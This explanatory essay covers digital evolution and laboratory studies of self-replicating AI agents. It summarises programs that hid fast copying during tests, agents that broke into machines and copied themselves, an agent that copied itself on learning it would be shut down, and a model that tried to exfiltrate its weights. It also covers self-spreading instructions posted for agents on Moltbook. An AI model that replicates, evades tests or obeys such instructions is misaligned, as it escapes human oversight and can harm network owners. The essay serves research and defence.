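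Ray started each run with a single hand-written program, the ancestor, which was 80 instructions long and only copied itself. It found the patterns that marked its beginning and end, and subtracted one address from the other to get its length. It reserved a block of memory of that size, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and set the copy running. Making each copy took a little over 800 steps, and about 375 programs soon filled the memory.

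### Parasites, resistant hosts and cheats

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps of a run. One kind, 45 instructions long, could arise from a single mutation. The ancestor marked the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100. If a mutation changed this to 1110, the pattern that marked the end of the program, the program measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only that much.

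The resulting offspring had no copying routine, but it could find a neighbour's and use that to copy itself. This parasite was shorter than its hosts, so it was quicker to copy. When parasites became too common, hosts grew scarce and most parasites had no copying routine within reach. Those parasites made errors, the reaper deleted them, and the hosts recovered.

Some programs of 79 instructions resisted these parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, its descendants soon died out. Resistant programs dominated some runs for long periods, until a 51-instruction parasite got past their resistance. It differed from the 45-instruction parasite in one place, where seven instructions had replaced one. Ray tested 14 other 51-instruction parasites against the resistant host, and all failed.

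Parasites of parasites, or hyper-parasites, evolved too. One was 80 instructions long and differed from the ancestor in 19 of them. When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's. The parasite's processor time then went into copying the hyper-parasite, which drove the parasites to extinction.

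The survivors were closely related, and some evolved into 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only beside similar programs, because each relied on a neighbour to pass control back to it. Cheating programs of 27 instructions then appeared between them and captured control as it passed.

Ray had written none of these strategies, and the programs had no foresight. Tierra is therefore strong evidence that parasitism, resistance and ways around resistance can arise without a designer. But Ray made them possible by letting programs run one another's code. Operating systems normally prevent this, though package libraries like npm create a similar opportunity. Tierra also had no defenders who learned, as the administrators who fought the Morris worm did. Its reaper followed the same rules throughout.

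Communities with parasites were sometimes more diverse than those without. With mutation turned off, Ray ran self-copying programs of 20 different lengths together, and only eight lengths remained after 30 million steps. When he repeated the experiment with a parasite added, 15 of the 20 remained after 35 million steps.

Short programs had an advantage when every program received the same amount of processor time. The smallest self-copier to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. When Ray gave longer programs proportionally more time, program length stayed near 80 instructions for hundreds of millions of steps, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million steps.

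Two populations died out after their programs had grown much longer still. At Ray's usual mutation rates, copying an 80-instruction program introduced an average of 0.03 to 0.08 errors, and copying a 1,000-instruction program would introduce 0.4 to 1. Ray suspected that few of the long programs could produce accurate copies. Selection had favoured longer programs at each step, even though the added length made the whole population less able to survive.

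### Avida

Inspired by Tierra, Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown designed Avida in 1993. Each program in Avida has its own cell on a grid and cannot run its neighbours' code. It copies itself with occasional errors, and *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) counts the result as real natural selection because all three of Lewontin's conditions hold. Researchers can also reward a program for completing a logical task by letting it run faster. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) explains that a faster program also copies itself sooner. Avida is partly a breeder scenario because people choose the tasks, but the programs copy themselves.

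Richard Lenski and colleagues (2003) used Avida to study how complex abilities evolve. The hardest task they rewarded was EQU, which compares two 32-bit numbers. Lehman, Clune and colleagues report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) that EQU evolved in about half the populations, each time in a different way, using between 17 and 43 instructions. Some of the mutations that led to EQU were harmful when they arose. Two of them halved the program's fitness, but later mutations built on them to complete the task.

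Lenski's team also ran 50 populations in which they rewarded EQU but not the simpler tasks, and EQU evolved in none of them. As in Godfrey-Smith's account of the eye, selection could build a complex ability only when some earlier stages were useful.

### Programs that behaved differently under test

Ofria once tried to stop Avida's programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so that he could study how they coped with high mutation rates. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant for a while, then began to rise.

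The test gave the programs the same inputs every time. Lehman and colleagues describe programs that evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. These programs appeared unable to reproduce in the test, but outside it they reproduced faster than their ancestors.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but copying speeds continued to rise. Some programs performed the tasks that sped them up at random, only some of the time. A program that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then speed up in the main environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage in the main environment and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

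The test removed the fast programs it could detect, so the fast programs it missed survived and left the most copies, though none of them intended to deceive anyone. Any test that decides which programs survive will favour programs that pass it, whether or not they have the property the tester wants. Ofria's account is an anecdote without counts, so it shows that evolution can defeat a test but not how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues connect such cases to the AI safety concern that a system optimised for a sensible-looking measure may satisfy it in an unwanted way.

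### Self-copiers from random code

Tierra and Avida both began with a self-copying program that someone had written. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started instead with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a language with only ten instructions. In each round, they paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the combined code and split it again. A program could overwrite itself or its partner as it ran. The researchers did not set a goal or reward any behavior.

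Self-copiers took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. Few of them can have been there from the start, because self-copiers took over within 128 rounds in only three of another 1,000 runs. They still took over about half the time when the researchers turned off random mutation and fixed the order of the pairings, so mutation was not necessary.

A single self-copier often failed to spread, as small groups of introduced animals often do. The researchers added one hand-written copier to each of 1,000 soups, and the copier took over in only 22% of them within 128 rounds. Half the time, a lone copier was the second program in its pair, where its partner's code could destroy it before it ran.

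The results depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of the language Forth, where a single byte could copy itself, self-copiers took over within 1,000 rounds in almost every run. In SUBLEQ, a language with just one instruction, the shortest self-copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose by chance in billions of executions. Yet when they added a hand-written one, its copies often took over quickly. So a replicator that would almost never arise by chance can still spread easily once someone writes it.

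Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another. Some of the same researchers have since revised this explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a way to detect a self-copier before it took over. The soup went through about 5 million programs on average before the first self-copier appeared. A search through purely random programs took about 29 million, but the average fell to 450,000 when the researchers made half the bytes instructions. A well-tuned random search was therefore faster than the soup. Interaction mattered for the takeover, because a self-copier can spread only by overwriting other programs.

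In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added tasks to a soup of 524,288 random programs. They used the machine code of the Z80, a real processor from the 1970s. Unlike the language Ray designed for Tierra, this code was not designed to tolerate mutation. But the programs were only 32 bytes long, and a random change is much more likely to break a long program that needs all its parts.

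A program that correctly evaluated a polynomial had more chances to interact with others, but it still had to copy itself. The first successful self-copiers used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they overwrote programs that could evaluate polynomials, and the number of solved tasks fell. Later self-copiers needed only a few bytes for copying, which left room for code that solved the task, and the number of solved tasks rose again.

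When Cicala and colleagues penalised programs for running a long time during the mathematics test, 32-byte programs evolved that could distinguish the test from an ordinary interaction and ran less code during the test. The researchers had forbidden nothing, so these programs were not getting around a ban as Ofria's had.

### Language models as a source of variation

A language model can suggest changes to a program that are much more likely to work than random ones. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer. A program can copy itself around the memory, search for opponents, or plant instructions that crash any program that runs them. The last program running wins.

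Without selection, a program written by the model beat an average of 1.7% of the human-written programs. For each of 294 human programs, the researchers then ran a 1,000-step search for a program that could beat it. Of the human programs, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one of the evolved programs. But a single evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9% of them on average, so most were specialists.

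The researchers next evolved a series of programs, each against all those before it. Later programs did better against programs written by humans that they had never faced, and one beat about 80% of them. Separate runs produced programs that behaved increasingly alike, although their code remained just as varied.

This was a breeder scenario, because the researchers' algorithm chose which programs to keep and modify. Some programs copied themselves during a battle, but the next generation did not come from those copies. But the experiment shows that a language model can produce the working variants that worms have lacked. Earlier attempts to breed Core War programs without language models succeeded mostly in small versions of the game.

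In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) made the language model itself the replicator. A tiny model with about 1.2 million parameters memorised a 1,791-byte program for training a new model on the program's own text. When prompted, the model reproduced the program with occasional errors. A sealed test environment then ran this copy to create the next model.

Hintze produced 60 offspring over three generations. Of these, 43 had exact copies of their parent's text, and the errors in the other 17 were all fatal. One error, for instance, saved the new model under the wrong file name. Hintze then added comments to the text. The computer ignores comments when it runs a program, and a harmless error in one passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring, and to all 20 offspring of one of those. Errors could therefore be inherited, but only in the few places where they didn't kill the lineage.

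Writing such a replicator no longer requires a human programmer. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the original, and when Hintze gave nine leading models a description of the test environment, five wrote working replicators. Copying a large language model's file is cheap, but exact copies cannot evolve, and Hintze found that reproducing a model by having it teach its offspring is still technically and economically infeasible.

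### Why digital evolution stalls

Tierra produced several new ways of life early on, but its programs did not keep becoming more complex. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* reports that researchers have long recognised this problem in Tierra and Avida, and gives the usual explanation that the programs soon exhaust the possibilities of a simple environment. It also estimates how much of each Tierran program's code affected what the program did. All the evolved programs it lists scored lower than Ray's ancestor program, and one with 397 instructions scored about half as high.

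Avida's researchers add tasks partly to prevent such stagnation, according to *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra*. But *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) describes complexity in a single Avida environment rising for a time and then leveling off at a maximum that the environment sets. Complexity rises further only if someone supplies a richer environment.

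Ray hoped that a version of Tierra spread across a network of computers would evolve a greater diversity of programs. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* compares the idea to the Amazon rainforest, where Ray thought diversity depended more on interactions between species than on the physical setting. Cicala and colleagues have since shown that connecting populations can help programs evolve to solve hard tasks. Populations that worked in isolation on one hard task consistently failed, even when the researchers rewarded partial progress. When the researchers linked 32 populations with different tasks, programs that had solved easier problems spread to other populations and became starting points for solving harder ones.

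A richer environment may not be enough, because selection can also remove the variation it depends on. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a lineage that copies itself more accurately usually does better in the short run. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which programs could evolve their own mutation rates. Selection reduced the rates to zero, which prevented further adaptation. Hintze found that selection also made the tiny language models copy themselves more accurately, and warns that a language model, unlike any living thing, could stop mutating altogether. This limit does not necessarily apply when variation comes from outside the lineage, as it did when GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the Core War programs.

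## Laboratory tests of AI agents that copy themselves

Hintze's tiny language models had to train their offspring, but a large model's trained parameters are files that an agent can copy like any others. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether AI agents can set up working copies of themselves on other machines. The earliest agents failed at most steps. By mid-2026, some could spread through a small network for a week without human help.

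### What the tests measure

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model instructions and runs the commands it writes. A working copy needs both. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, make copies of itself and cope with new obstacles. The four simple agents they built could complete only the easiest of the test tasks.

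Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, set a stricter standard for self-replication. The agent must gain access to another machine, move its model and harness there, start the model, and start the harness so that the copy responds to requests. The copy must also keep running if the original stops. An agent built on a closed model such as Claude cannot meet this standard just by copying its harness, because both copies would stop if the company running the model switched off its servers. For a lineage to continue, the copy must also be able to repeat the process.

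*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether an agent can copy itself (capability) from whether it tries to (propensity). Most studies measure capability, usually as the share of attempts that succeed. The reproduction number (R) also depends on how many attempts an agent makes before someone removes it. An agent that succeeds in 10% of attempts has an R of 2 if it makes 20 attempts, and 0.5 if it makes five.

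### Copying on request

The first widely discussed success came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They told each agent to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". The Qwen agent succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama agent in five, and neither refused in any trial.

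The copy ran on the same device as the original, so the agent did not have to break into another one. It still had to work out how its own software fitted together, and the Llama agent failed to do so in three trials. Another trial failed because an agent shut down its own model while trying to fix a problem. The researchers also asked the agents to pass the instruction on to their copies, and both models produced successful chains of copies.

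The team's 2025 study tested 32 models in ten trials each. This time the copy had to run on a separate virtual computer, and the researchers gave the agent the address and login details. Eleven models succeeded at least once. The best two succeeded in seven trials each, and a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. Models with higher scores on general tests tended to do better.

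Ten trials are too few to show that a system cannot copy itself. A system with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten about 60% of the time. The count of 11 systems may therefore be too low, even though it includes some that managed only one copy.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested more capable models and reported little risk. Pan and colleagues suspect that those tests failed to bring out the models' full abilities. They had changed their own harness so that the model planned several steps ahead, but the companies had published too little about their harnesses for a direct comparison. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepted that the 2024 agents had plausibly crossed a red line, but noted that they did not technically meet the standard for autonomous replication and adaptation used by METR, an organisation that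 evaluates AI models. The post argued for distinguishing several red lines.

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, a set of tests that Sid Black and colleagues published in 2025, divides replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights (its trained parameters), installing a copy and keeping that copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

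RepliBench scored models on their chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is a generous measure, because an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time would score 52%. RepliBench also tested the tasks separately, so a high score did not mean that a model could complete them all in sequence. According to Air and colleagues, the institute later reported that success on its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, and that it had seen no spontaneous attempts to replicate.

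### Copying without being asked

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models tasks in which copying themselves would help, but did not tell them to do it. Each agent ran as an online service on a cluster, a group of computers whose management software can start or stop copies of a service. In one task, the agent had to keep the service working as requests piled up. The researchers ran ten trials per model and counted how often the agent made more copies than it needed.

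Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5 72B both completed the task every time, so they would have scored the same on a test that measured only success. Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 copies in total and never more than it needed, while Qwen2.5 72B made 66 and exceeded what it needed in all ten trials.

In the other task, the agent had to keep the service available while an automated process kept shutting down parts of it. This time Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in nine out of ten trials and Qwen2.5 72B never did, the reverse of their earlier results. A model's restraint in one task was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Zhang and colleagues concluded that more than half of the models had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled copying under such pressures.

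They also argue that threats to an agent's survival can override its restrictions, but the effect they found is so small that it could easily be due to chance. When they forbade OpenAI's o4-mini to use the cluster's resources, it made copies in two trials instead of nine. When they added that failure would lead to its shutdown and replacement, it made copies in three, and the number of trials with too many copies rose from none to two.

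The excess copies need not reflect any drive to survive, because the agents' job was to keep a service running and extra copies are an ordinary way to do that. The copies of closed models were also incomplete, because Claude stayed on outside servers and the cluster ran more copies only of the harness that called it.

Other experiments come closer to testing whether a model will copy itself to avoid being replaced or changed. In one of the Fudan trials, an agent read that an upgrade would permanently shut it down, and copied itself to another machine. Its instructions included keeping the system running but did not mention copying. Air and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials,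 compared with 0.5% in a control condition. These results show that a model can try to copy itself without being told to, but researchers designed the situations to elicit this behavior.

### Breaking into other machines

The agents in these tests already had access to the machines they used. In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published tests in which the agent had to gain access itself. Air and colleagues told each agent to break into a named computer, install a complete copy of a model and harness there, and start the copy. The researchers had built each target with one easily exploited flaw and no defences.

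The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which stay on company servers, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The study's highest score therefore measures how well one model can install another. The table gives results for the first target.

| Model | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
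| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues emphasise the rates that exclude refusals because they wanted to know what the models could do. They add that further training can remove an open-weight model's tendency to refuse. The rates for all runs, including refusals, are a better guide to how these particular models would behave with the same instructions.

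The researchers next tested whether copies of Qwen3.5-122B could make further copies. The copies succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third, again excluding refusals. The targets differed, so the lower rates do not mean the copies were worse than the original. With only one attempt per agent, a chain of three successes would have happened about once in 900 tries. The researchers could continue the chain because they saved successful copies and ran them many times.

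In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. The agent copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made a third in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the experiment. Each copy received the original prompt along with the model, so people had to supply the goal of spreading only once. Every copy of Code Red similarly carried the worm's instructions.

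Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reported that outside experts thought it was too soon to panic. One of them, Casanova-Mazet, said "what is genuinely new is the trajectory", pointing to the rise from 6% to 81% among Anthropic's models within a year.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that real systems have defences their test targets lacked. They also think the main obstacle to spread outside a laboratory is probably finding vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run these models. They did not test whether agents could search for such servers. But they argue that AI systems are getting better at attacking defended systems, capable models are shrinking, and GPUs are becoming more common.

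A copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and the study cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, an agent could make 240 attempts in ten days. Even with a 6% success rate, it would make about 14 copies if it could find 240 machines as vulnerable as those in the laboratory. The supply of suitable machines may therefore limit R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, more than the failure rate does.

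AI companies had meanwhile lowered the priority of replication in their safety policies. By the time of the study, OpenAI no longer treated this capability as a reason to delay a model's release, and Anthropic had dropped it from a list of capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards.

### A week on an isolated network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test of how far self-copying AI agents could spread. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines to resemble a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They released one agent and instructed it to take over as many machines as possible and copy itself to them. The agent used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU.

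The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. The agents copied themselves to an average of 20.4 machines per run. The longest lineages reached seven generations, and the average was about five.

Every machine had at least one known weakness and could reach all the others, and none had active defences. Guan and colleagues say that this density of weak machines is artificial. The results show what agents can do when targets are plentiful, but not whether they could find the few weak machines in a well-defended network.

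Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded. The agents made up for this by trying again, and one copy could succeed where another had failed. Once they controlled a machine, they started a copy 88% of the time, largely because of tools the researchers had written for packaging and launching copies. The agents often made mistakes when they did these steps without the tools.

The copies in the main experiment were also incomplete because the agents copied only their harness. The researchers ran the model itself on a shared pool of GPUs to save equipment. In a separate test on machines with their own GPUs, the agents tried to install the model as well and succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

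The agents took about five days to reach half of the 33-machine network. The number of copies at first grew at a roughly constant rate, unlike the near-exponential early growth of Code Red. New copies seem to have done little to speed up the spread, though such a small network leaves little room for exponential growth. Guan and colleagues note that the slow spread would give defenders more time than earlier worms did, but they expect this advantage to shrink as models become faster and cheaper to run.

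Earlier worms such as Code Red and WannaCry each carried a fixed way of attacking, so one patch could stop them from spreading to new machines. The Toronto agents adapted far better, devising a separate plan for each machine. Three extra machines had weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended. When given published information about these weaknesses, the agents gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

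An outside analysis, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), considered this stronger evidence that AI worms can adapt than that they can operate covertly. It noted that patching, isolating infected machines, dividing up networks and cancelling stolen passwords would still block the worm's routes. Guan and colleagues recommend several of the same defences. They deliberately left out features that would hide the worm, but warn that an attacker could add them. They also argue that their prototype's weaknesses are not limits on AI worms in general.

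### Smaller models and household devices

A self-copying agent could use many more machines if its model did not need a powerful GPU. Zhou and Freeman studied this possibility for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), which considered cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

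Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process. These tests were simplified, and Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that some security steps had been removed. GLM-5.2's success is therefore stronger evidence that an agent can combine the steps than that it could carry them out on devices in people's homes.

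Zhou and Freeman predicted that small models would match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small self-copying agents might be possible soon afterwards. They expect such agents to spread slowly, with numbers doubling over days, whereas the Slammer worm infected most of its targets in ten minutes. If the number doubled every three days, one infected device would lead to a million in about two months, provided that nobody removed any copies and there were enough vulnerable devices.

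Slow spread would give defenders time to respond, but household devices are hard to clean up. The Conficker worm survived for years on neglected computers, and people probably think even less about the software in their ovens. Defenders would also have no central server to switch off.

The Japanese trade publication クラウド Watch covered criticism that Anthropic was stoking fear with the report (*Anthropicが「AIワーム」を予告 「恐怖をあおる」との批判も*, 2026). Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones, so it has a commercial interest in how people see the risks of open-weight models. That is a reason for other laboratories to repeat the tests, though Palisade and the Toronto team had already found related abilities in open-weight models.

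### Copying and evolution

These studies show agents multiplying, but none has shown natural selection among the copies. In the Fudan and Palisade experiments, successful copies normally had the same model and harness as the original, though Palisade's copies differed in details such as where they stored files and how they started up. Air and colleagues note that these differences could make copies harder to detect, but do not report that the differences made some lineages more successful than others.

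The Toronto agents had more scope for inherited change. Each new copy received its parent's information about which targets remained, and the agents shared any passwords they found. This sharing helped the whole population, so it gave no lineage a lasting advantage.

Some agents also rewrote parts of their own code after failed attempts, although nobody had told them to improve it. The main results are averages across machines and runs, so they cannot show whether any agent passed on a change that helped its descendants spread.

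Seven generations would be too few to detect a small advantage in copying. If 10% of the agents had a change that let them leave 5% more copies than the others, their share would rise to only about 13.5% after seven generations, which is less than one extra agent in a population of 20. A change that doubled the number of copies would raise that share to about 93%, if there were enough machines for all the copies. A longer experiment on a larger network, with records of what each copy inherited and how many descendants it left, could test for selection directly.

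AI worms need evolution less than earlier worms did, because they can plan, which tumours and toads cannot do. Conficker stopped changing when its creators abandoned it, whereas the Toronto agents could devise new attacks without anyone rewriting the agents. But copies of the same model tend to share its weaknesses, much as genetically identical crayfish may be vulnerable to the same disease. The Toronto agents had particular trouble with web applications and some Windows systems. Making more copies gave them more attempts at those tasks but did not make the model better at them.

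## What spreads among AI systems already in use

In the laboratory tests, agents copied themselves because researchers told them to or set tasks that encouraged it. AI systems in everyday use spread in three other ways. People download a model's weights and build new versions from them. Agents and people repost text that tells other agents how to behave. Agents sometimes recruit other agents to join what they are doing. Researchers have recorded all three in the field, but few of the records cover all of Lewontin's conditions (variation, heredity, and differences in how many copies each variant leaves).

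### Families of models

Hugging Face runs the largest public library of AI models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined its records of 1.86 million models. Developers who adapt a model can tag the new version with the original's name, and they used these tags to draw family trees. Some adapted models are fine-tunes, which are trained further on new data. Others are quantizations, compressed versions that store each parameter less precisely.

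One of IBM's Granite 3.1 models had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Only 18 came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those had offspring of their own. Some lineages on the site ran to nearly 40 generations.

A fine-tuned model inherits its weights directly, because its training starts from a copy of the parent's. Laufer and colleagues compared models' documentation and the labels developers attach to them, such as licence, language and task, rather than their weights. They counted two models as similar if their labels shared many terms, especially rare ones. Models from the same family were more alike than models paired at random, but they were less alike the more generations separated them.

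Sibling models, meaning those adapted from the same parent model, resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each offspring changes a random tenth of them. An offspring would share 90 traits with its parent but only about 81 with a sibling. If every offspring instead changed the same ten traits in the same way, siblings would share all 100. Developers must therefore have been making similar changes to different copies. Some of the similarity may come from software that fills in labels and documentation for developers, since about 30% of adapted models had documentation marked as automatically generated.

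The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–offspring pairs, usually from a company's restrictive terms to more permissive ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on an adapted version to include the licence. When developers replaced it, they most often chose licences with no such rule, possibly in breach of Google's terms. Adapted models also listed fewer languages than their parents, often only English, and their documentation was about half as long. In 23% of pairs, the offspring had a different main task from its parent.

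Laufer and colleagues suggest that such trends are responses to pressure from the market and developers' habits. They do not by themselves show natural selection. A permissive licence can become more common because developers keep switching to it, even if models with that licence have no more descendants than other models.

Models vary greatly in how many descendants they have. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had more direct offspring than any other model, while most of Granite's offspring had none of their own. The study observed variation, family resemblance and unequal copying, but it did not establish that inherited traits caused some models to be copied more than others. A famous maker or good timing could also explain the differences. People did all the copying, which makes this a breeder scenario.

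The family trees are incomplete because they include only the relationships that developers recorded. Models of different sizes also appear as separate families, even when one company released them together.

### Instructions on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Many of the agents on it use OpenClaw, a free harness that stores an agent's standing instructions and memory in files. An agent can save part of a post to those files, so a post could change how the agent behaves after the conversation ends. If the saved text also included an instruction to repost it, the text would be a replicator.

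To measure how often posts contain instructions, Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched 39,026 posts by 14,490 agents for words and phrases such as "run", "must" and "how to". They found at least one in 18.4% of posts, though a post can contain "must" without asking anyone to do anything. Replies to these posts were more likely to include a warning than replies to other posts. The researchers could not tell whether any agent had followed an instruction, so their findings don't show how far any instruction spread.

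Exact copying was common. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) attributes 16.1% of all messages to seven templates that agents posted word for word. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that 51.2% of comments were exact duplicates of templates, one of which appeared 10,637 times. Some texts left far more copies than others, but exact copies add no new variation, and a count of duplicates does not show where each copy came from. One script posting a sentence 10,000 times produces the same count as 10,000 agents that each read the sentence and pass it on, but only in the second case do copies lead to further copies.

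The site's own instructions had a clearer effect. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied 1.3 million posts from about the first 40 days of the site. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until the site's operators made it an explicit step in the agents' checklist. Agents received these instructions from one central source, so the instructions did not need to pass from agent to agent.

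In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) searched 1.4 million Moltbook posts for text that spread from agent to agent. They removed a spam campaign that accounted for about half of the posts, then used a keyword search followed by a language model to narrow the rest to about 2,000 posts, by some 400 accounts, that seemed designed to make other agents pass them on.

The most prominent example was an invitation for agents to post in a community called "askmoltys", add the full invitation to all their future posts, and save this rule in memory. Seven accounts wrote most of the posts, at such regular intervals that one person probably controlled them all. A few other agents copied the invitation, but the copying stopped soon after the seven accounts did. Papadopoulos and colleagues found no sign that one persuaded agent had ever passed the invitation to another. This pattern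 is expected when the reproduction number (R) is below 1 and someone keeps introducing new cases.

A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down. It was also popular with people, who may have told their agents to join. Its posts included a command that would replace an agent's instruction files, but agents other than the promoter made fewer than ten of the posts containing it.

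### Why the messages died out

Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran experiments that help explain these failures. They used a language model to write and revise messages, keeping those that spread best between agents. They then tested the messages on a chain of agents that met in pairs and, after each conversation, kept only what they had saved in files. Some messages survived ten steps along the chain.

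The messages often changed as they spread. One first told agents that they depended on American technology and should support American dominance. Later versions told agents only that they depended on the type of computer they ran on. In several such cases, the message's original purpose faded but it spread as well as before. Agents passed on some parts of a message and reworded others, so the experiment produced both heredity and new variation. But the researchers chose which messages to develop and arranged every meeting, so this was a breeder scenario and can't be used to estimate R in the wild.

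In a private replica of Moltbook, no message that relied on agents to copy it spread beyond the first agent. The agents had many other posts to read and were more suspicious of them. When an agent did repost a message, it often changed the wording so much that the new version persuaded no other agents.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune to them. The researchers tried to breed messages that could overcome the warning in Claude Haiku 4.5, but none of more than 150 spread beyond one agent. Messages usually died out without a clear request to pass them on, but that request made them easy to recognise. The researchers caution that a more sophisticated message might get around the warning.

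### Chatbot personas that users pass on

People can also spread text on behalf of a chatbot. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes chatbot users, mostly of OpenAI's GPT-4o, who came to believe they had awakened a conscious being. Lopez found very few cases from before 2025 and a sharp rise in April of that year. The chatbots in these accounts adopted a mystical persona preoccupied with spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Many of the users then posted large amounts of the persona's writing on Reddit.

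Some of this text could recreate the persona. Lopez uses "seed" for a short prompt that brings out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spore" for a longer record that lets one particular persona continue elsewhere. Users sometimes moved a persona to another company's model this way, often at the chatbot's suggestion. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of this kind.

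If this account is right, the cycle runs from a persona to a user, then to a public post, then to another person's chatbot. The evidence for it is thin. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts for ones that fit the pattern. A search like that can show that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Lopez tested only a few seeds and judged the results by their general feel. Nobody counted how many new personas each seed produced, so the claim that some personas spread better than others is an assumption.

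Resemblance between personas is weak evidence that one descends from another, because language models can produce the same themes independently. When Papadopoulos and colleagues asked a model to write self-spreading messages from scratch, 96% mentioned consciousness or persistence, compared with 99% of messages that had gone through selection. When they removed hints such as references to memory loss from the request, the from-scratch figure fell to 53%, which is still high for messages with no common ancestor. They note that similar themes appear in Lopez's cases.

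Lopez also reports that some users were upset to find other people posting what they had thought were their own discoveries. This could also happen if the personas had arisen independently. Biologists faced the same question with tumours, and could tell a contagious cancer from many separate ones only by comparing DNA. A comparable test for personas would check whether unusual wording from one user's posts turns up in another user's chats.

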